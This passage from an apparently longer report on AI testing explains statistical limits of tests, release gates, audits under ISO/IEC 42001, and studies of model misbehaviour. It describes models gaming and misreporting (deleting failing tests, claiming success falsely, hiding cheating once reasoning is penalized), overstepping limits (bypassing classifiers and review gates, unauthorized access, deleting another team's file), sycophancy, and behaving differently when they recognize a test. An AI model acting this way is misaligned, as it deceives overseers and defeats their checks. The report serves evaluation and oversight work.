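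A larger sample helps only if the trigger can appear in it. If someone cleaning the test data removed customers with similar payees because they looked like duplicate records, the failure rate in the test would be exactly zero. The chance of passing, (1 − 0)ⁿ, would then be 1 for every n, so the component would pass even a test with 100 billion requests. The bound would still be correct, but only for the cleaned data. Similarly, testing an agent on any number of CoinRun levels with the coin at the end shows only how it behaves on such levels.

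A system can also fail when the difference between test and use is less clear-cut. The National Academies committee describes a drone-racing system, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed it. Even a thousand more wins on the original track would not have shown how the system would perform on the new one.

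Targeted tests can expose a fault with few requests. If a tester suspects that similar account numbers cause trouble and writes one request containing them, the component fails on that request. If such requests caused a failure only half the time, five of them would have a 97 percent chance of exposing the fault.

Targeted tests can also support a much stronger claim after a repair. If the repaired component correctly handles 300 different requests containing the trigger, its failure rate when the trigger is present is below about 1 percent. Since the trigger appears once in a million requests, it causes fewer than one wrong payment in 100 million requests. Random testing would need 300 million requests to support the same limit.

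That saving applies to only one trigger, and testers must know what the trigger is, know how often it occurs, and write test requests that resemble the real ones. Testers who do not know the trigger can work through a list of suspicious conditions, which is practical for 1,000 conditions taken one at a time. But the wrong payments in this example require two conditions together, and 1,000 conditions form almost 500,000 pairs. If three conditions had to coincide, there would be about 166 million combinations. Hazard analysts and people who know the system well can help by identifying which combinations are worth trying.

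### Unnoticed failures and new versions

If testers recognize only a fraction r of the failures that occur, n tests with no recognized failures put an upper limit of about 3/(r·n) on the estimated failure rate. If they notice one failure in ten, that limit is ten times higher than if they noticed every failure. If they notice none, as when they judge a boat-racing agent by its score, the tests set no limit.

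Efforts to recognize misbehavior can fail at an unexpected step. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and disclosed three incidents. It had used an AI agent to find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, but the agent missed some. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, and the missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. Dividing three incidents by 141,000 transcripts would therefore have given a precise rate for the wrong group of transcripts.

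A model can also mislead the person who checks it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher peralice describes skimming runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The grader seemed to be wrong, based on what the model wrote about its solutions. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the model had given numbers that differed from those in its code in ways that mattered.

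Retraining affects the last premise, because a clean record applies only to the version that produced it. If Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars received a retrained model every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. A month without a death would show only that the death rate is below about 164 per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. Even after decades, no single version would have driven close to the 275 million miles.

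Developers can rerun old tests on each new version, and simulation makes this easier. But if they keep adjusting the training until the system passes a fixed set of tests, passing becomes weaker evidence of how the system will behave in situations those tests don't cover.

Developers also carry over some confidence from one version to the next. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the language model Claude Mythos Preview, argues partly from the record of earlier Claude models. Those models had shown no warning signs of dangerous, coherent goals in heavy use, and Anthropic had developed the new one in broadly similar ways. The company gave this argument less weight than before because capabilities had increased more than in previous releases. Using old evidence this way is reasonable, but developers have to judge which changes matter because the formula cannot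 determine that.

### Systems that can recognize a test

Everything so far applies to both pedestrian detectors and chatbots. The premise that a system behaves the same way in tests and in use raises a further problem for large language models and the agents built from them, because they can recognize a test and adjust their behavior. Their training data includes a lot of text about AI testing, and test scenarios often contain hints, such as a company with an implausible name or a password left in plain view. A pedestrian detector may do worse on real images than on simulated ones, but nobody has shown that such a detector changes its behavior because it recognizes a test.

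Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it has already made some tests unusable. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behavior to represent what it would do in a similar real situation.

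A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic examines the model's internal activity as well as its text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card (the developer's published report on a new model) for Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioral audit. Of individual conversation turns, 6.5 percent showed awareness only in the internal activity, and 0.8 percent only in the text.

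Later system cards use a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

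If models recognized tests at random, this would do limited damage to the statistics. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and recognizes 43 percent of 1,000 clean trials. The other 570 trials still count, so the bound rises only from 0.3 to about 0.5 percent. But recognition is unlikely to be random. For Mythos Preview, the clear cases of recognition were mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those that hinted at testing. If the circumstances that would trigger the worst behavior also reveal the test, testers lose the trials that matter most, as the bank did when it removed the trigger from its data.

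Anthropic gives several reasons for continuing to trust its tests. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal states could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far only modestly affected its behavior. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered the 29 percent rate low enough that, together with other evidence, it still had a reasonably comprehensive picture of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

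The other evidence matters here because some of it does not come from tests. The risk update for Mythos Preview draws on trial use inside the company, monitoring of training, experience with earlier models, and separate tests of how well the model can act covertly. These sources are often independent, so a model would have to produce misleading evidence in several of them at once. Anthropic concedes that a model could in principle be so careful to avoid detection that it did nothing suspicious for many months after release. In that case, a clean record would not be sufficient evidence. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because they were poor at acting covertly and some intermediate failure would probably have given a warning.

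That argument weakens as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected. It also raises the assessed risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents.

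In monitored internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. These records have the advantage of coming from real work. Even a low rate can produce many cases at high volume, since 0.01 percent of a million completions is 100.

cheema's main criticism is that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior, in direction or in size. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount a good result. Developers could get closer to one by running the same scenario with and without signs of a test. peralice did a small version of this by adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's moved only from 57 to 53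 percent.

The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The added line may also work partly as a reminder to behave well, which would lower the rate even in a model with no tendency to deceive its testers. Still, a fall of that size in one environment is hard to call modest. Anthropic had used that word about an older model.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show an effect, but Lynch and colleagues cannot rule out that the model behaved as it did partly because it recognized the scenario as artificial. A model that treats a scenario as a story may play the villain, and testers may then overestimate how dangerous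 it would be in real use.

Removing a model's awareness of being tested through training is also difficult. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, described an experiment on this in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. His team filtered out every training example that mentioned being tested, but the model's awareness still rose during the reinforcement learning that followed, even though the training run was very small. He expects the same result for anyone who trains modern models this way.

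### Models that side with the grader

A model could also do well in tests because it has learned to do whatever earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its work. This form of goal misgeneralization is unusually hard to expose. Developers can move a coin to test whether a model is seeking the coin or the place where it usually sits, but every training task has a grader. A model that follows the grader therefore behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

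Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They took two copies of a model and trained each further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded a certain way of writing loops in program code and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. The measure is the difference

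R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f),

where f is a feature of the code and R is the share of solutions that contain it. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

Each step guards against a particular mistake. If the researchers had just stated the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognized a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the stated conflict as a test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer. If the documents had described only the grader, a well-intentioned model might have assumed that users wanted the same thing.

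The team checked the method on three models it had trained, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On the three other sets of tasks, it wrongly put the grader slightly ahead of users for the model trained to please users, which the researchers attribute to that model being weakly trained. They also tried the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

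They then applied the method to four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

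The results on honesty are more troubling than those on programming style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking that promise. For this test, the documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
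|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. As a side effect, both sets of documents reduced the early snapshot's promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because so much of their text was about honesty. That makes the separate percentages hard to interpret, but the gap's growth from 16 to 78 points does not depend on them.

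OpenAI did not release these snapshots, and o3 is now an old model, so the study does not establish how strongly current products side with their graders. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. They expect the tendency to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account on OpenAI's website, recommends looking for it during training instead of waiting until after release.

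Testers who examined the late snapshot while it believed that honesty earned a reward would have measured a failure rate of about 9 percent, and more trials would have made that figure more precise. If the same model then came to believe that only finished work counted, it would break its promise in 87 percent of cases. The task would be the same, so comparing the tasks in the test with those in use would have shown no difference.

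## Release gates in software quality assurance

A single test result would not have described the late snapshot of o3 well, and software companies don't normally rely on one. They put a new version through a series of release gates and other checks on its way to users, and each provides a different kind of evidence.

| Check | What the company does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Reruns earlier tests on the new version | Something that used to work and no longer does |
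| Offline evaluations | Scores the version on fixed collections of questions or tasks | Changes in the abilities and behavior that the collections cover |
| Expert trials | Has experienced staff use the version freely | Oddities for which nobody has written a test |
| A/B tests | Gives the version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users | Changes in whatever the company measures, such as ratings |
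| Staged rollout | Extends the release step by step | Problems that appear only in wide use, ideally before everyone has the version |
| Rollback | Restores the previous version | Nothing new, but it ends the exposure |

Regression tests suit conventional software best because a tester can store the correct output and compare it with the new one. A language model rarely words an answer the same way twice, so testers usually score many answers and compare the averages. An average can stay the same while one kind of answer improves and another gets worse.

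A/B tests also depend on averages. Suppose a new version gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations. A trial with 100,000 conversations would contain about ten such cases. Even if all ten users switched from approving to disapproving, the approval rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, which is well within chance variation. Someone would have to read the affected conversations to find the problem.

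### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained in detail how the update had got through the company's checks.

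OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each one, it tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in a single model. The training used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe and whether users liked it. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

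Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal favors a candid answer over a flattering one by 10 points. One change shifts the balance toward flattery by 6 points, and another shifts it by 5. Testing each change separately would not reveal a problem, because the candid answer would still win. With both changes, however, the flattering answer wins by 1 point, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

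OpenAI tested the combined model, and the offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress.

This was partly an ordinary lapse in quality assurance. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Engineers who follow the V-model keep a record of requirements and tests, which would have exposed the gap.

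The A/B test had a deeper flaw, because OpenAI judged these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and testing with their ratings makes that model look better. Testing with more users would have made the result more precise but still misleading. The CoastRunners score had the same weakness as a test of the boat, since the boat was trained to maximize it.

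Some testers in the expert trials did warn that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although sycophancy was not explicitly on the list of things they were checking and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results from the evaluations and the A/B test, launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) argues that the company's biggest mistake was letting the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests override the testers' judgment.

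The criticism is fair, but hindsight makes the choice look easier than it was. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier versions that turned out to be fine. If they had doubts about most versions, this warning was weak evidence of a problem. A company that wants to use such impressions as a release gate should record them before each launch and compare them with what happened afterward.

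The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The staged rollout did little to limit the harm because all users had the update before the company understood the problem. Monitoring and rollback worked well and ended the exposure about five days after it began, but they could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

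### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an indirect measurement or testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to expert trials, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. It said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

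The company kept at least one of these promises. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes results of a sycophancy evaluation. The promise to block launches because of testers' impressions is much harder to check, since companies don't have to publish the versions they abandon. Outside testers can now check part of the result. The security startup Gray Swan includes sycophancy among the benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests.

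Some of the reforms could catch more kinds of misbehavior than others. A sycophancy evaluation should catch another sycophantic update, but it would not detect a model that became manipulative in some other way. Testers who use a model freely might notice that too, but their warning would only prevent a bad release if the company were willing to delay a launch because of a vague complaint.

### How coding agents game their tests

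The sycophantic update passed because OpenAI did not measure the right behavior. A coding agent can influence the gate itself, because it can often read, run and change the tests its program has to pass.

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a program that recognizes leap years, and provides three tests. The program must answer "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for 2023. A correct program checks whether the year is divisible by 4, with an exception for most years that end in 00. The agent could instead write a program that answers "yes" only for 2000 and 2024, which would pass all three tests but be wrong about 2028. The agent could also change the expected answers, delete a failing test or alter the program that runs the tests. These are all forms of specification gaming.

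Tests catch ordinary mistakes more easily than the errors of an agent that fits its program to the tests. A programmer who forgets the leap-year exception for century years does so regardless of which years the tests contain, so a varied set of tests has a fair chance of exposing the error. The agent makes errors only where there are no tests, so a perfect result is almost no evidence that the program works on untested inputs.

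This also happens in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a set of tests. It failed to convert one, deleted it, and reported with a check mark that the tests were converted. A normal test run would have shown no failures afterward, but a gate that compared the list of tests before and after would have revealed the deletion.

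Zhang's team at the research group Transluce used an AI judge to review about 8,600 real coding sessions. Of the sessions from a public collection, 1.8 percent contained a severe case of overstating success, and 1.9 percent contained a severe case of weakening monitoring or review without permission. Some agents bypassed a gate by adding code to a project's main version without authorization or by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved it. In Transluce's own sessions, the corresponding rates were 0.1 and 0 percent. Neither set of sessions is a random sample, so neither shows how often a typical company should expect such behavior.

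### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in early December 2026, compares models under the same conditions. Its test of reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, covers 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives most of the following results:

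| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than manipulating tests. In one run, an agent tasked with freeing up storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The run would have passed a check of available space.

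The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between a few percent and more than half is too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. It funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so readers have to rely partly on its conflict-of-interest policy.

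A company that chooses a model with a low rate reduces its risk, but the rate applies to agents in Gray Swan's scenarios. The same model can behave very differently when it works with others.

### What happens after a gate rejects a cheat

Release gates were designed for settings where a fault goes no further once a test rejects the faulty program. But AI agents often work in teams that share their results, so other agents can learn from a rejected program.

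In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School describes 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems that contained one faulty test. The test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code for particular test inputs or tampering with the tests, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore pass the faulty test only by breaking the rules.

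Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Seven percent of its agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33 percent in the first round of teamwork, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced most of this increase to a sentence in the team instructions that described the gate, saying that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Giving single agents that sentence also raised cheating, to 30 of 68 agents.

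After the first round, agents could read their teammates' programs. When the shared record contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the programs. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected programs stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated (34 percent). In another experiment, copying fell from 96 percent to 68 percent when Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater.

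Cheating may have spread for two reasons. Agents may have treated an "accepted" label as permission, and they often mentioned the label when they explained their choice. Agents can also learn from a cheat how to pass a test that they could not pass honestly, even when the cheat is labeled "rejected". The results support both explanations, since agents copied accepted cheats more often but also copied many rejected ones.

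The experiments probably overstate the problem for everyday programming, where most tests are correct and an honest solution can pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect depended strongly on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

Evidence from real use is less clear. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents exchanged ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test through a message board they weren't supposed to use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says it is uncertain how strongly the cheating spread, because agents that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

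Vaid recommends that a system accept a program only after it passes tests hidden from the agent. A warning from an honest agent also helped when the shared record showed a cheat without a label, reducing the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the cheat had an "accepted" label, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the warning, so the timing of the warning matters. A further step would be to delete rejected cheats from the shared record, but nobody has yet tested whether that stops the spread.

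### Penalizing the evidence

To find cheating that tests miss, a company can review what an agent did and wrote while it worked. Asking the agent afterward is not enough. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, and all five took forbidden shortcuts. When the institute asked them about the shortcuts, they called their behavior wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

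A model's written reasoning often reveals more than its actions and outputs, because models that plan to cheat frequently write down the plan. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 OpenAI paper, found that a second model could detect cheating far better by reading this reasoning than by seeing only actions and outputs. The second model could even be weaker than the one it monitored.

OpenAI's researchers also used such a monitor in training, penalizing any reasoning that mentioned a shortcut. The agents became more capable and better behaved with light training, but with heavier training they continued to cheat and stopped writing about it.

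Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which Google also applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26 percent, and the share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

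If the number of cheats rose in line with those signs, 100 cheats at the beginning became 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. An engineer who tracked only the language in the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, Google found that the mentions stayed roughly constant. This supports its conclusion that the penalty made the mentions disappear. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. More generally, evidence becomes less reliable once training rewards a model for changing it, and this applies to thumbs-up ratings and visible tests too.

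### Do new tests catch the next failure?

Software teams normally respond to a failure by adding a test that should catch the same fault if it returns. Over the years, the tests become a record of past failures. On this view, failures such as the GPT-4o update and the cheating agents help improve release gates.

Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs, and the later Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent. The test items are private, so Anthropic presumably did not train the model on them. This is some evidence that the improvement extends to new tasks, at least where the kind of cheating is familiar.

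In *Every Model Cheats*, Michael Kouremetis (2026) of the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, each with three versions of the instructions. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. A release gate based on the pass rate would have overestimated their ability by more than half.

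Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. However, four models cheated more under stricter instructions. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions toward probing the computer systems that ran the test, so a team that checked only for web searches would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

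Lists of forbidden methods have the same weakness when a program enforces them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that had to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A filter blocked four commands, but one agent found that another command could redefine the symbols in a statement, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The platform automatically accepted such proofs and added them to a shared library, where other agents found them. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

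A gate that measures the intended result can catch an unfamiliar method of cheating. For the leap-year program, a tester could compare the answers for 400 consecutive years with a reliable calendar that the agent cannot change. The program that recognizes only 2000 and 2024 would fail, even if the tester did not know how the agent had cheated. Hidden tests work for the same reason, as long as the agent can't find them and they cover enough cases.

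Such a measurement is harder to design for a chatbot because there is no reference answer for how much sympathy to show a user who wants to quit a job. OpenAI can score a model on a collection of such conversations, but the scores depend on the judgment of whoever writes the criteria, and the collection may not cover the next problem. Open-ended trials by experts and reports from users remain important because they can reveal failures that nobody named beforehand.

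Even a known failure can recur if nobody enforces the safeguard against it. In March 2025, OpenAI published its warning about penalizing a model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic later accidentally exposed this reasoning to the training signal in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It was at least the company's second independent incident of this kind. An automatic check before each training run that the program assigning rewards has no access to the reasoning would have been a more direct remedy than another evaluation of the finished model. Someone in the company has to be responsible for adding that check and making sure that nobody skips it.

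## ISO/IEC 42001 and the audit of management systems

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing work with AI. A company that adopts it has to decide who is responsible for each part of that work, what those people must do and which records they must keep. An outside auditor can then check whether they do it.

The requirements roughly follow the order of the work. Managers identify the AI systems that the company develops, provides or uses, and decide which parts of the business the management system will cover. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns roles. Staff then assess the risks and choose measures to deal with them. They also carry out an impact assessment of possible effects on individuals, groups and society. While the systems are in use, staff monitor them, internal auditors check the company's work, and top management reviews the results.

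If someone finds an unmet requirement, which auditors call a nonconformity, the company has to deal with it. ISO/IEC (2023) defines corrective action as eliminating the cause and preventing recurrence. By that definition, a company that fixes one wrong answer without asking why the model gave it has not taken corrective action.

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most methods to the company. It deliberately omits specific guidance on management processes so that companies can draw on other standards and their own experience. For example, one control requires a company to define and document how it will verify an AI system, but the company chooses the tests. Very different organizations can therefore use the standard, but a company can also conform without ever testing whether a system has learned the intended goal or a substitute.

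### How a company selects controls

A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a rule that someone other than the developer must approve a release. According to RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*, Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives. The controls cover policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessment, system development, data, transparency, responsible use and relations with other companies.

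Guides to the standard give different impressions of whether all 38 controls are compulsory. Vanta, which sells compliance software, says in *ISO 42001 requirements* that the annex is "normative", so companies must implement the controls and show evidence of them, but adds that not every control applies to every organization. RiskProfs emphasizes that companies select the controls that fit their risks.

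Companies following ISO/IEC 42001 have to consider every control in Annex A, but they don't have to adopt them all. The annex is normative, which means that it is part of the standard's requirements. Companies must also write a statement of applicability, in which they document the controls they need and justify each inclusion or exclusion. According to a note in the standard, a company may not need every control in Annex A and may add its own. For example, a company that only buys AI could leave out controls on developing it, if it explains why.

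Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing the controls, is also normative. Annex C lists possible sources of risk, but only for information.

The choice of controls depends on the risk assessment. Developers who have never heard of specification gaming will not list it as a risk, so they will have no reason to include a control for it.

### What an auditor samples

A certification audit usually has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the main documents and judges whether the company is ready for the second. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. For a new model version, these records might be the risk assessment, the test report, the approval and the notes from a review of monitoring data. A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*.

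Auditors who check a sample of records are more likely to find a frequent lapse than a rare one. Suppose a company released 60 model versions in a year and skipped the impact assessment for three of them. An auditor who picks eight versions at random has a 35 percent chance of including at least one of the three. If the company had skipped the assessment for half of its versions, the chance would be more than 99 percent. A single bad model has only a 13 percent chance of being in the sample. Even then, the auditor will normally read its file rather than test its behavior.

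Auditors also need to know enough about AI to ask useful questions. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) describes it as an addition to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) links the need for specific competence criteria to how new this certification market is.

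Another concern is independence, since a certifier that helped a client build its management system would later have to audit its own advice. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which the Indian accreditation body uses to review certifiers, reproduces a clause that allows them to teach public courses if they give only generic, publicly available information. This permission does not extend to in-house training for a client. Certifiers may also look at a client's organization before the audit, but only to determine the scope and whether the client is ready. These rules reduce the incentive to be lenient but don't remove it, because the client still pays for the audit.

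### A model that is wrong and well documented

Suppose a software company sells an agent that pays invoices. It should pay only for goods that have arrived. The company trains it on 50,000 past invoices and rewards it for making the same payment as an experienced accountant. For every one of these invoices, the supplier had delivered the whole order. The agent learns to pay whenever the invoice matches the order. It can read delivery notes, but they never affected its reward.

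A builder then starts using the agent, orders 100 windows and receives 60. The agent finds the order, notices a mistake in the tax, corrects it and pays for all 100. An auditor who visits the software company that month might find these records:

| Record | What the auditor finds | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy and roles | Top management has signed the policy, and the agent has a named owner | Nothing relevant |
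| Risk assessment | Staff listed "pays the wrong amount" and set a payment limit of €50,000 | Reasons why the agent might pay too much |
| Impact assessment | Staff considered harm to small suppliers from late payment | Harm to customers from payment for missing goods |
| Data record | Staff documented the sources and checked a sample of the accountants' decisions | The number of partial deliveries, which is zero |
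| Test report | The agent matched the accountants on 99.6 percent of 2,000 new invoices | Any test with a partial delivery |
| Monitoring record | The owner reviews failed payments and supplier complaints every month | Overpayments, about which suppliers rarely complain |
| Corrective action record | Staff found the cause of an earlier currency error and fixed it | Nothing relevant |

These records are genuine, and most reflect careful work. The auditor might well find no nonconformity even though the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

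A good auditor could still get closer to the problem. If the company developed the agent for retailers, the auditor could ask what staff did before they sold it to a builder. If a procedure required a new risk assessment and nobody carried one out, that would be a nonconformity. Carrying out the assessment might then raise the issue of partial deliveries. In that case, the audit would have helped to expose a misgeneralized goal without the auditor running the agent.

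### What customers can conclude from a certificate

ISO/IEC says an organization that conforms to the standard can generate "evidence of its responsibility and accountability" for its role. This evidence concerns people and records, and defenders of the standard can point out that ISO/IEC never promised well-behaved models. The evidence still has some value. Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, an auditor who compared OpenAI's rules with its test plan could have noticed that the plan had no sycophancy evaluation, without knowing how the model worked.

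The standard can also help with failures that nobody predicted, because it requires a company to monitor its systems and respond to problems. The builder would eventually count the windows and complain, and the software company would then have to look for the cause. Many companies would do this anyway, but a company that must show its records to an auditor every year is less likely to forget.

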